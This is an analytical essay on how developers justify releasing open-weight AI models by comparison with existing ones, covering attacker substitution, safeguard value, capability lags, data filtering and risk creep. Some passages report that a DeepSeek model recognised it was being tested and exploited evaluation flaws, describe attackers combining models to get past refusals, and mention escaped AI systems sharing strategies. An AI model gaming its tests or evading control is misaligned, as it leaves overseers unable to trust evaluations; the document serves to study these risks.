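- Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release. Scale AI looked at general misuse, Handshake AI at conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI at weapons and cyberattacks, and Apollo Research at scheming and sabotage. According to Thinking Machines, they found no meaningful increase in real-world risk over existing open models.
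- In a fine-tuning study, the company tried to bring out the models' worst-case capabilities with versions whose refusals it had suppressed.

Thinking Machines describes suppressing refusals but doesn't mention training the models further in dangerous subjects, which OpenAI did. This omission may matter less than it seems, because OpenAI attributed most of the gain in its own biology version to removing refusals and adding web browsing. Still, a specialist attacker might draw more dangerous capability out of Inkling than this study did.

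Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) compares the model with five open-weight ones: Nemotron 3 Ultra, Kimi K2.5, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It also lists three closed models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the scores, as percentages, are:

| Test | Inkling | Best of the five open-weight rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, difficult academic questions (text only) | 29.7 | 40.1 (GLM-5.2) |
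| GPQA Diamond, advanced science questions | 87.2 | 91.1 (Kimi K2.6) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, tasks on a computer's command line | 63.8 | 82.7 (GLM-5.2) |
| MMMU Pro, questions about images | 73.5 | 79.0 (Kimi K2.6) |
| FORTRESS, refusing harmful requests | 78.0 | 77.6 (Nemotron 3 Ultra) |
| StrongREJECT, resisting attempts to get round refusals | 98.6 | 99.8 (Kimi K2.6) |

Inkling scored below at least one open-weight rival on each of the 18 tests of general ability with text or images. That makes a large advance in dangerous ability less likely, but it does not rule one out in a narrow field such as virology. FORTRESS and StrongREJECT measure refusals, which an attacker with the weights can remove, and OpenAI had criticised earlier open releases for relying on this kind of evidence. Thinking Machines did test dangerous knowledge with the refusals suppressed, but its card does not give scores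 for weapons or cyberattacks, margins over particular rivals, or the size of increase that would have been material. Readers can check that Inkling is generally weaker than GLM-5.2, but they have to trust the company on the claim on which it based the release.

Audio deserves more attention than it gets in Inkling's model card, which has no audio scores for open-weight rivals. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) has them for one rival, MiMo V2.5. Inkling beats MiMo V2.5 on all three audio tests, by 56.6% to 30.4% on one of them. Because Inkling was ahead of the open-weight model its developer chose for comparison, audio was a natural place to look for new kinds of misuse, although the tests have nothing to do with weapons and better audio may be harmless. OpenAI, by contrast, could argue that gpt-oss would be of limited use in a laboratory because it could not process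 images.

Accessibility matters more for Inkling-Small, which needs 180 gigabytes of graphics memory in compressed form, while Inkling needs at least 600. The smaller model still scores higher on GPQA Diamond, 89.5% against 87.2%, and on a standard test of software repair. The company reached the same conclusion for both models in almost the same words and did not report separately how much the lower hardware requirement would help an attacker.

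Thinking Machines Lab changed the order of release for its next model. It offered Inkling 2 Small through its own service first and planned to publish the weights a week later, after outside safety testing (*Introducing Inkling 2 Small*, 5 November 2026). Testers could still prevent publication during that week, though announcing the date in advance puts some pressure on them to finish and on the company to go ahead. The new model is also harder to compare with existing ones. It beats Kimi K3 on some coding tests and loses to it on others, so a developer can no longer point to one existing model that is better at everything.

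### What a sound comparison needs

Equal elicitation comes first, meaning testers should put the same effort into bringing out what each model can do. They should remove every model's refusals, give each the same tools and spend about the same amount on further training. Doing this in full is expensive, since OpenAI assumed an attacker with a budget in the millions and would have had to repeat the work for each of its three open-weight rivals. A cheaper plan would remove refusals and add browsing for every model, and reserve the full training for the new model and its strongest competitor. A developer that cannot afford even that can still use an unequal comparison, but only if the new model had the better elicitation and is still not ahead.

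The comparison also has to include all the strong rival models, chosen separately for each dangerous skill. OpenAI found that no single open-weight model was consistently the best in biology, so leaving one out could lower the baseline on some tests. Developers should state the date they fixed the list of models. If a stronger rival appears before release, they can report results with and without it to show whether it changes the conclusion.

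Readers need to see the plausible range for the lead on each test as well as the scores, and to know in advance which tests will count. If two models are equally good and each test has a 1 in 20 chance of wrongly showing the new one ahead, ten independent tests have a 40% chance of producing at least one false lead. A developer could therefore dismiss an unwelcome result, such as the one on TroubleshootingBench, as bad luck. It would be better to repeat the test with new questions, because the lead would probably reappear only if it were real.

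Finally, the developer must fix the tolerance before it sees the results, and should explain why an increase of that size would be acceptable. A number of test points means little until someone relates it to what attackers could do, for example through an uplift study like Meta's, but with one group of volunteers using the old model and another using the new one. METR would ideally have developers publish their risk thresholds and keep them the same across models. It accepts that new tests make this difficult, and suggests that developers could instead update the thresholds regularly and show them to the public or to outside reviewers before testing begins. Developers could follow the same procedure for a tolerance.

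## Whether attackers would use the older model instead

Judging a new model's risk against existing models assumes that attackers would use an older model if the new one weren't released. If they wouldn't, the release can add risk even when the two models' test scores are identical.

### GovAI's three conditions

GovAI examined whether attackers would switch models when a company lowers its safeguards because an equally capable rival has weaker ones. Publishing weights is an extreme version of that decision, since anyone can then remove the model's refusals. The risk of misuse stays the same only under certain conditions. GovAI lists three and does not claim that the list is complete.

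| Condition | What has to be true | GovAI's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Attackers know about the risky model that already exists | Questionable |
| Low switching costs | They can move to it with little trouble | Questionable |
| No complementarities | Using both models together gives them no extra benefit | Unlikely |

These verdicts rest on reasoning, not on data about real attackers, and they don't hold equally well for every kind of harm.

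GovAI argues that attackers may not know which model is the most dangerous and may pick a famous but less capable one. For cyberattacks, this argument is less convincing now than when the brief came out in October 2025, because evaluators have since published results from which attackers can learn which open-weight model to use. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but anyone who reads their post learns that the model is both capable and easy to misuse. Attackers are less likely to know which model to use for biological weapons, because developers publish less about that risk. Thinking Machines, for example, gave no weapons scores for Inkling.

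GovAI concedes that switching models is probably easy in most cases, but models differ in the hardware they need and in how easily people can connect them to other software. Moving from a closed model to an open-weight one may be especially hard. Price is not an obstacle to that move, at least for hacking. UK AISI put the cost of one long simulated attack at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Attackers also don't need to own a server, because hosting companies run open-weight models for customers, although a host may notice what the customer is doing.

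A new model could still add risk by being cheaper. V4-Pro did not get as far in these attacks as GLM-5.2, but if someone released a model that matched GLM-5.2's performance at V4-Pro's price, an attacker could make 38 attempts for the cost of one attempt with GLM-5.2.

How freely attackers switch models also depends on their skills and resources. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* describes attackers by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. It argues that developers should specify these before they test a model, and finds that they often leave them implicit. A funded group with engineers can run almost any published model, so it can switch almost freely. A novice working alone may try only the model that a friend mentioned and that runs on a laptop. The assumption that attackers would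 use an older model instead is therefore weakest for novices, and OpenAI defines its High level in biology by how much a model helps them.

### Using two models together

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) provides the main evidence for GovAI's doubt about complementarities. Many harmful tasks have hard parts that are harmless in themselves and easy parts that are plainly harmful. A capable closed model will do the hard parts and refuse the rest, while a weak open model will attempt anything but can't manage the hard parts. An attacker who divides the work between them may complete the task without having to get round the stronger model's refusals.

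The researchers paired leading closed models of early 2024 with weaker open ones. On one programming task, the best-known pair succeeded 43% of the time, while neither model managed more than about 3% alone. A single model that did all the parts itself still mostly failed, so dividing the task did not explain the gain. The benefit varied a lot, and one weak model that succeeded 25% of the time alone reached only 31% with its best partner. The percentages are rough because the tasks were artificial and another AI model graded the results, but grading errors are unlikely to account for a jump from 3% to 43%.

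Success generally rose as either model improved. A new open-weight model can therefore add risk even if it is less capable than the best closed models, because it may work better when combined with a closed model than older open models did. A developer who tests each model separately will miss this. Jones and colleagues suggest that even a perfectly aligned model could have a large marginal risk for this reason, and they recommend that developers keep testing combinations after release. A developer who finds a dangerous combination after releasing open weights can only warn people about it.

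OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss partly addressed the problem by using a version of o3 without refusals to represent attackers who split up their requests. Pairing gpt-oss with that version should add little if gpt-oss is weaker at every relevant skill. But *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* does not show how much gpt-oss would add for someone who had only the ordinary o3, the kind of pairing Jones and colleagues studied.

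The attackers in the 2024 study needed two models because no open model could do the hard parts. GLM-5.3 can build a working cyber exploit by itself, so splitting the work this way probably matters less for hacking than it did. Combinations still matter where models have different strengths, such as when one plans well and another knows more biology. Testing every combination is impractical, since ten models make 45 pairs. A developer could instead test the new model with the strongest closed model and with the strongest open-weight model in each dangerous field.

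### One hundred would-be attackers

Suppose 100 people want to carry out the same attack. Each has a 5% chance of success with no capable model, 30% with either the existing open-weight model or an equally capable new one, and 40% with both. The numbers are invented. They give these expected successes:

| What the attackers would do | People | Successes before release | Successes after release | Added |
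|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the existing model if they can't get the new one | 70 | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| Use only the new model, because they don't know the existing one or can't run it | 20 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Use both | 10 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 25 | 31 | 6 |

In general:

added successes = non-switchers × (chance with one model − chance with none) + people using both × (chance with both − chance with one)

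The release raises the number of successes by almost a quarter, even though the two models are equally capable. Someone who compared their test scores would estimate the added risk at zero.

The added risk is zero if all 100 people would switch and nobody gains from using both models. It is close to zero when the existing model is well known, costs no more to run, has the same strengths and weaknesses as the new one, and is already circulating in versions with its refusals removed. A late and unremarkable release by a small company may well meet all these conditions.

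Now suppose the new model is the first of its ability to run on a laptop, and 60 people rather than 20 could use only the new model. If another 30 would switch and 10 would use both, the release adds 16 successes. A release can also add successes when the two models have complementary skills. If 80 people would switch, 20 would use both models, and using both raised the chance of success to 60%, the release would add 6 successes even though every attacker had access to the existing model. Publicity could also bring in people who would not otherwise have tried, raising the total number of attackers above 100.

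Nobody knows what proportion of attackers would use the older model instead, but a developer could learn something about this by giving volunteers a harmless stand-in task and a budget, letting half of them use the new model, and leaving everyone free to find other models. Most uplift studies assign the tools, which guarantees that the control group knows about the old model and can run it. Letting people search would test whether they know about the old model, how hard it is for them to switch, and whether they use several models together. The volunteers would still differ from criminals, who may be more persistent or better connected.

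### Accidents and loss of control

The argument that people would use an older model instead applies to those looking for a way to do harm. Someone who follows a chatbot's bad medical advice was not looking for a dangerous model and would not have sought out another, so the number of accidents grows with the number of users.

Suppose an existing model has a million users and causes 10 serious accidents a year, or one for every 100,000 users. A new model with the same accident rate takes 300,000 of these users and attracts 200,000 people who had used neither model. The people who switched face the same risk as before, but there are now 1.2 million users in total and 12 accidents a year. GovAI thinks structural risks, which arise from the way AI changes institutions and incentives, might also grow with the number of risky models in use.

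Tse and colleagues note that users can undo an open-weight model's alignment with custom training. Accidents are also harder to correct when weights are open. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. In April 2025, outside evaluators found that an update to the closed GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI could not have done the same with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

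The risk of losing control of AI depends on the number of systems rather than the number of attackers. In GovAI's example, where each model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is about 10% for ten independent models and 39% for fifty. The models probably wouldn't be independent, and those trained in similar ways may fail in the same circumstances, which would lower the chance that at least one escapes. GovAI worries that the risk could instead increase, because escaped systems could exchange code and strategies and become harder to control than any one of them. In either case, a new model isn't safe just because a dangerous one is already in circulation.

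### What a safeguard is worth

Likewise, strong safeguards on one model don't stop attackers who can switch to an equally capable model without safeguards. The value of a safeguard against deliberate misuse can be worked out in three steps.

1. As long as no weakly safeguarded model can do the same dangerous task, the safeguard prevents a certain amount of harm each month.
2. After some months, a weakly safeguarded model of equal ability appears and attackers switch to it.
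3. From then on the safeguard prevents nothing, because attackers can get the same help elsewhere.

value of a safeguard = harm prevented per month × months until an equal without safeguards appears

A safeguard that prevents four attacks a month will prevent 20 in total if the new model leads by five months, but none if the model is already behind, because attackers can use the better model instead.

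The second step assumes that every attacker switches. If 20% do not, and people use the safeguarded model for two years, it keeps preventing 0.8 attacks a month for the remaining 19 months. That is about 15 prevented attacks on top of the original 20. Anything that makes attackers less likely to substitute one model for another therefore makes an old safeguard more valuable and a new release more dangerous. A developer is being inconsistent if it assumes that attackers switch easily when it publishes weights, but that they rarely switch when it claims credit for its model's refusals.

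In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyber exploits by itself, to selected defenders. Fasano and colleagues say that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a similarly capable model. Z.ai announced that model, GLM-5.3, on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On that schedule, the restriction gave defenders a lead of between four and five months.

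Defenders' head start can help even after it ends, because attackers cannot exploit a flaw that everyone has already repaired. But defenders must repair flaws as well as find them, and the head start is worth much less if users install the repairs late. A published repair can even help attackers before users install it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the research group's findings, includes a test of GLM-5.3 on Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

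In July 2026 an article in Lawfare went further and called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It recommended that governments spend less effort on guardrails for leading models and more on their own cybersecurity. The formula partly supports this view. No developer can protect the world indefinitely by safeguarding one model, but a delay of several months is still useful, especially to the defenders who have to do the work the article calls for.

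### How long a lead lasts

For a closed model with strong safeguards, the relevant period is how long open-weight models take to catch up. UK AISI estimates this lag at four to seven months for cyber capability. On short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it, and in long attacks on simulated networks it matched one released almost seven months before it. The institute treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it used fewer of them. It made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so it may have slightly overestimated the lag.

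CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model similar to GPT-5.2 overall, which implies a lag of about six months, and to Claude Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks, which implies a lag of about four. Barry based the estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* on a cyber index built by Epoch AI, on which GLM-5.3 was the leading open-weight model. The most recent estimate comes from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5, and the two models performed about equally on three new simulated networks.

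| Date of estimate | Ability | Lag behind closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | General | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | General | About 6 months | CAISI |
| July 2026 | Cyber | About 4 months | CAISI |
| July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months | UK AISI |
| October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| December 2026 | Cyber | About 5 months | AISI |

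At four prevented attacks a month, a lead of four to seven months amounts to 16 to 28 prevented attacks. All these estimates describe past lags, because nobody can measure a lag until an open-weight model has caught up. In July the institute warned that its figure did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made that spring. By December it could report that the gap had "broadly held". The next lag has already begun. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run. Testers had switched off the cyber safeguards that are meant to stop attackers from getting this kind of help when the models are in public use.

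A lag in overall scores can also overstate how long protection against a particular danger lasts. A lag of six to seven months puts GLM-5.3 at the level of early 2026, before Mythos Preview existed, so by that measure it had not caught up with Mythos Preview. But GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, the ability that had led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview.

How much one open-weight model adds to the others depends on how long it leads before another open-weight model matches it, not on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. That lead is often much shorter than the lag. In the scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026, DeepSeek-V3.2 had 146.5 points at its release on 1 December 2025. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on 27 January 2026, and Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on 20 April. DeepSeek-V3.2 could therefore have led for at most eight weeks, and Kimi K2.5 for at most twelve.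 These leads are uncertain because the plausible ranges for the three scores overlap. Over the same period, open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of 8 points.

The harm from a model's lead over other open-weight models can be measured in additional attacks. If a weakly safeguarded open-weight model gives attackers a new ability two months before any other open-weight model would have, and closed models' safeguards had been preventing four attacks a month, its early release allows eight more attacks. A developer who cites the four-to-seven-month lag behind closed models to show that its model is harmless is using the wrong figure, because a model six months behind the closed frontier can still be the first open-weight model with a dangerous ability.

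### Whether filtering the training data lasts longer

The safeguards that matter most for an open-weight developer are those that survive release. Filtering the training data is the most promising of these, but the results so far conflict.

OpenAI filtered dangerous material out of the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. To see whether this had worked, it compared gpt-oss with its closed model o4-mini, which was about as good on general tests but whose biology data had not been cut in the same way. OpenAI trained both models not to refuse and expected o4-mini to do better at biology. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that gpt-oss did about as well as its general ability would suggest. OpenAI concluded that filtering had brought no "easy wins" and that attackers might not gain much quickly by putting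 biology data back.

This is fairly weak evidence against filtering in general. The two models differed in other ways, and a fact that appears in 1,000 documents would still appear in about 500 after the dataset is halved.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien and colleagues, is more encouraging. It found that filtering was more than ten times as effective against harmful retraining as defences added later. Casper and colleagues, who include O'Brien, report that its filters used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. But the filters also removed many harmless documents.

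Casper and colleagues see a tentative pattern across this and other studies. The effects of filtering seem to last when developers remove data on an entire field of science or engineering. Filtering works less well for narrow scientific topics and simple tendencies, such as toxic language or a willingness to answer harmful requests. It is unclear whether it can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. It is also unclear whether larger models need more thorough filtering, since they learn more from each example. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* similarly says that filtering may prevent misuse more robustly than other methods, but that the techniques for protecting open-weight models are still immature.

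Even an effective filter, like other safeguards, protects only until someone restores the missing knowledge and posts the result, or until an equally capable unfiltered model is released, whichever happens first. If restoring the knowledge would take attackers six months but a rival publishes an unfiltered model after two, the filter protects for two months. Making the filter twice as hard to undo would not extend that period. It would protect for the full six months only if the other leading open-weight developers filtered their data too.

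Attackers might also use a filtered model together with an older, unfiltered one. The filtered model could plan the work and run the software while the older model supplied the biological knowledge. The filtered model could also search the web for what it had never learned. A worst-case test should therefore include retraining the filtered model and giving it access to a browser and an unfiltered model.

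## Whether successive releases raise the accepted level of risk

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the model becomes part of the baseline for judging later releases. If each new release is allowed to be slightly more dangerous than the last, the baseline keeps rising, and it doesn't come back down because nobody can recall the weights. Critics of existing-model baselines fear this outcome. It could happen under particular conditions, but the releases since 2024 only partly fit the pattern.

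### Two ways standards could fall

GovAI describes two ways the accepted level of risk could rise, one sudden and one gradual. In a "race to the bottom", one company abandons a safety norm and the others quickly weaken their own safeguards to avoid losing business. In the "boiling frog" version, many companies each make a decision that raises risk a little. Each may be right that its own contribution is small, but nobody notices the total increase. GovAI considers both scenarios plausible unless a regulator steps in or somebody monitors the total, and thinks both could happen even if every company measured marginal risk perfectly.

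The Frontier Model Forum uses the term "risk creep" for a gradual increase in risk, in which many models each add too little to cross a threshold for new risk but together could produce a large increase. The Forum also warns that an irresponsible developer can shift the baseline for everyone. Its members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, so some of the companies that use these comparisons have acknowledged the problem through their own industry body. But the Forum does not recommend a fixed baseline, arguing that a standard frozen in 2023 could hold back careful developers while others continue with weaker safeguards, and would ignore changes in the threat that are unrelated to AI.

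GovAI also points out that one company's reasons may not apply to another. Meta's 2025 framework allowed the company to weigh a model's benefits when deciding how to release it, which could justify weaker safeguards on a very useful model. A rival using that model as its baseline could then weaken its own safeguards, even if its model was much less useful.

### How a small tolerance adds up

Let C be the greatest dangerous capability that anyone can get from public weights, and let d be the tolerance. Suppose developers may publish any model that scores up to C + d. If each of n releases uses the whole tolerance, then

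C after n releases = C at the start + n × d

For example, on a scale from 0 to 100 with C = 40 and d = 3, the first release reaches 43, the second 46 and the tenth 70. Every release passes because it is only 3 points above the one before, but the tenth is 30 points above the starting level.

A risk limit of 50 would stop this increase by blocking the fourth release, which would score 52. Developers could still release models that score up to 50. Measuring the tolerance from a fixed starting point also caps the score. A 3-point tolerance counted from 40 never allows more than 43, however many models are released.

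Most releases would not count as steps, because only a model that beats the strongest existing one raises C. Epoch AI's scores suggest that a new open-weight model took the lead twice in the 20 weeks to 20 April 2026. At that pace, ten steps would take a little under two years.

In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, the newsletter writer thezvi describes gpt-oss as one such step. OpenAI made a smaller, cheaper and more effective model, and released it because it was not too much more effective than what people could already download. thezvi adds that "that process can then repeat", but concedes that the small difference hardly matters if Meta, DeepSeek and the other developers will publish whatever they like anyway, because OpenAI's release then doesn't lead them to take further steps.

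Whether accepted risk ratchets up depends on how developers respond to one another. If every developer judges new models against those already released, each slightly riskier release allows the others to release something slightly riskier still. A developer that is alone in following this rule doesn't affect anyone else's decisions, though it could still raise its own level of risk by treating each of its models as the baseline for the next. The ratchet therefore becomes more likely as more developers adopt comparison rules, unless those rules include a limit.

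### When the rule allows no increase

With d = 0 and perfect measurement, the rule cannot ratchet C upward. A new model may be at most as capable as the strongest existing one, so C would remain at 40 even after a hundred releases. Total risk could still grow, for example because a new model was cheaper to run or caused more accidents. C would rise only if someone made a measurement error, ignored the rule or included closed models in the baseline.

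Measurement error raises C even when it is purely random. Suppose three published models all have a true score of 40, and chance moves each test result up or down with a standard deviation of 2 points. A developer who takes the highest of the three results as the baseline will tend to pick one that chance has raised. The expected highest result is about 41.7, although no model's true score is above 40. With ten such models, it would be about 43.1.

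Now a developer tests a new model with a true score of 42, and the result has the same random error. The model has about a 45% chance of passing by scoring no higher than the baseline. If it passes and the developer publishes it, C really is 42. Mistakenly refusing a harmless model does not cancel this out, because it does not lower C. A simple remedy for the inflated baseline is to test the highest scorer again and use only the new result, which would average 40.

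Some errors consistently favour release. If tests understate each new model by 3 points relative to the baseline, a rule that permits no increase will actually permit one of 3 points. Tse and colleagues warn that advanced models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that a later version of DeepSeek V4-Pro often showed signs of recognising that it was being tested in two standard sets of behavioural tests, and that it sometimes searched for the answers or exploited flaws in the testing environment instead of solving the problem.

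Finding answers this way inflates a model's score. An inflated score for an existing model sets the baseline too high, so the next model passes more easily, while an inflated score for the new model makes its release less likely. The direction of the error therefore depends on which models the testers check for it. In OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss, the largest known error made release less likely, because only gpt-oss had worst-case training.

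A published model can also become more dangerous after release. Tse and colleagues argue that a comparison on release day does not establish how much harm a model could eventually cause, because users can retrain it. They propose explicit triggers for new evaluations. Suppose better software tools raise the strongest public model from 40 to 44. C then rises to 44 without a new release, and the next developer may publish a model at 44 without using any tolerance.

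A developer who ignores the rule can do much more damage than random error. One release at 55 raises C from 40 to 55, and everyone else may then publish at 55 too. Those later releases don't raise C any further, so the first decision matters most.

Including closed models in the baseline has a similar effect, even if every developer follows the rule. If the best open-weight model scores 40 and the best closed model scores 60, a developer can publish an open-weight model that scores 60 and claim that it does not exceed the baseline. As closed models improve, C can rise with them indefinitely. An open-weight developer can avoid this by using only open-weight models as the baseline for C, or by counting only what attackers can get from a closed model despite its safeguards.

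### Rising capability and falling safeguards

GovAI's two versions are mainly about weaker safeguards, and a company can restore weakened filters on its own hosted service the next day. C measures capability, and a rise in C is permanent.

With open weights, weaker refusals mainly lead to more accidents and casual misuse, but weaker filtering of the training data leaves more of the dangerous knowledge in the model. A developer who stops filtering because a rival never filtered may therefore raise C directly.

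The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could promise safety standards at least as strict as the current industry baseline, and share enough information to make this possible. Whether this would prevent a decline depends on how the baseline is defined. Suppose it is the industry average, and five companies each stop 90 of every 100 dangerous requests. If one company drops to 30, the average falls to 78. If the other four lower their safeguards to match it, the average falls to 68.4, and if they match that, it falls to 60.7. After ten rounds, the four companies would be stopping about 36 of every 100 dangerous requests. Each would have met the industry average in every round, and each would still be more protective than the company that dropped first, as OpenAI's framework requires.

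To keep successive releases from raising the accepted level of risk, companies would need a minimum safety standard that did not depend on what other companies did, or a baseline set by the strictest company instead of the average one.

### The record from Llama 3 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

The main open-weight releases show how the comparisons have changed.

| Release | Date | Baseline for the comparison | Fixed limit also cited |
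|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (405 billion parameters) | July 2024 | People using internet search | None |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | No assessment published under Meta's framework | No assessment published under Meta's framework |
| gpt-oss | August 2025 | DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2, Qwen3 Thinking and OpenAI's closed o3 | OpenAI's High level |
| Inkling | July 2026 | Existing open-weight models | None stated |
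| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Gemma 4, Qwen3.6 and Kimi K3 | Meta's risk levels |
| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | None stated | Thresholds in Meta's framework |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Announced October 2026, weights in November | The "absolute frontier of cyber capability" | None stated |

Since Llama 3, most of the comparisons have been with other AI models, so "no significant added risk" can describe a far more capable model now than it did in 2024. In Concordia AI's assessment, for example, DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 beat human baselines on some biology tests, but its dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight models in all five areas tested. It would therefore attract attention when compared with human ability but not with the strongest open-weight model.

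A full ratchet also requires a chain, in which one model is accepted by comparison with earlier models and then serves as the baseline for a more dangerous one. None of the releases in the table clearly completes such a chain. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with models from developers who had not published comparable assessments. thezvi complained that Meta and DeepSeek did not visibly ask what malicious retraining could do when they released models. The later comparisons for Inkling and Muse Glimmer did not rely on gpt-oss.

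Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, comes closest to showing one release raising the accepted level of risk for the next. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 27 July (Krywko, 2026, *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*). Four days before that deadline, the British and American testing institutes released the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). K3 scored 32.2% overall, while leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). In August, Meta used K3 as one of its comparison models for Muse Glimmer. But the institutes were not deciding whether Moonshot could publish K3, and Muse Glimmer did not raise the level of risk further on Meta's six chemical and biological tests, scoring below K3 on all of them.

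This is only weak evidence that chains are rare, because some developers publish no baseline and the others may not list every model they considered. DeepSeek could soon produce a documented chain, because under its new policy it compares each candidate with the strongest downloadable model. That model might be Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot assessed partly by comparison with other models.

Moonshot says it removed cyber-related data from the training of K3.1 Pro. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) quotes the company as aiming not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

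| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Constantin takes the pledge to mean that Moonshot did not want to go beyond freely available models. If so, the comparison with those models made the release safer. Without the cuts, K3.1 Pro would have beaten DeepSeek's open-weight model by 4.8 points, but the released version trailed it by 4.7. K3.1 Pro still scored nearly 48 points higher than Moonshot's own model from July, so the same release can be an example of both restraint and a very large increase in what a developer is willing to publish.

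The quoted pledge also does not specify whether the "frontier" includes closed models. If the frontier does include them, Moonshot could have published a more capable model than K3.1 Pro and still kept the pledge, because it says that K3.1 Pro remains behind the best closed models. The limit would then rise whenever an American company improved a closed model.

### What the comparisons caused

Open-weight models have become much more dangerous since 2024, but this does not show that the comparisons caused the increase. Better training methods, more computing power and competition for users would probably have raised their capability anyway. Casper and colleagues cite research that found open-weight models consistently 6 to 12 months behind closed ones. The cyber estimates from 2026 are shorter, at four to seven months. One would expect such a lag if open-weight developers were following the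 field's general progress, whatever release rules they used.

The size of the increases also counts against the boiling-frog explanation. The difference between K3 and K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's test equals about 16 steps of 3 points, and Moonshot made that increase in one new version after roughly three months. In addition, the developers who relied most openly on comparison with existing models mostly published models that were level with their rivals or behind them. Other developers' models, such as GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, did much more to raise C for cyberattacks.

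A more informative question is whether a fixed limit would have blocked a release that a comparison allowed. If OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss was correct, a fixed limit would not have blocked it, because even the retrained model stayed below OpenAI's High level. thezvi called combining an absolute test with a relative one the right rule, provided that OpenAI would have withheld the model if it had failed. thezvi also reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt saw about a 25% chance that people would later judge gpt-oss to have been High, although Greenblatt thought that releasing it made the world safer overall. If gpt-oss was High, OpenAI applied its limit wrongly and then took further reassurance from the comparison.

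Meta also rated Muse Glimmer moderate or lower on its own scale, so the comparison was not the only basis for that release. Inkling's release depended more on comparison, because Thinking Machines did not state a fixed limit. A limit set well below the abilities of existing models might have blocked Inkling, but nobody can tell without scores for weapons and cyberattacks.

So far, there is little evidence that comparisons with existing models have let through a series of releases that a reasonable limit would have stopped. The comparisons may still have made developers more willing to release models. A company that sees a more dangerous rival model already online has less reason to spend months on safeguards or accept the commercial cost of waiting. This effect is hard to detect because companies rarely disclose which releases they considered and rejected, or what would have changed their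 minds.

One release can also help produce the next, even if no rule compares new models with those already released. thezvi worried mainly about distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's outputs. gpt-oss showed its unfiltered reasoning, and thezvi expected Chinese companies to learn from it and from OpenAI's training methods. If they did, gpt-oss also raised the capability of later models, an effect that test scores on release day would not include. This was a prediction, and measuring the effect would require evidence that later developers used gpt-oss and progressed faster because of it.

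### Signs that developers have become stricter

Standards do not only loosen, since several developers have made some of their rules stricter. Meta moved away from its "uniquely enable" test, and Google DeepMind deleted its statement that following its own protocols might depend on others doing the same. The Frontier Model Forum reports that Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline when it first assessed a model without safeguards, although it could consider its rivals later when deciding which safeguards to require.

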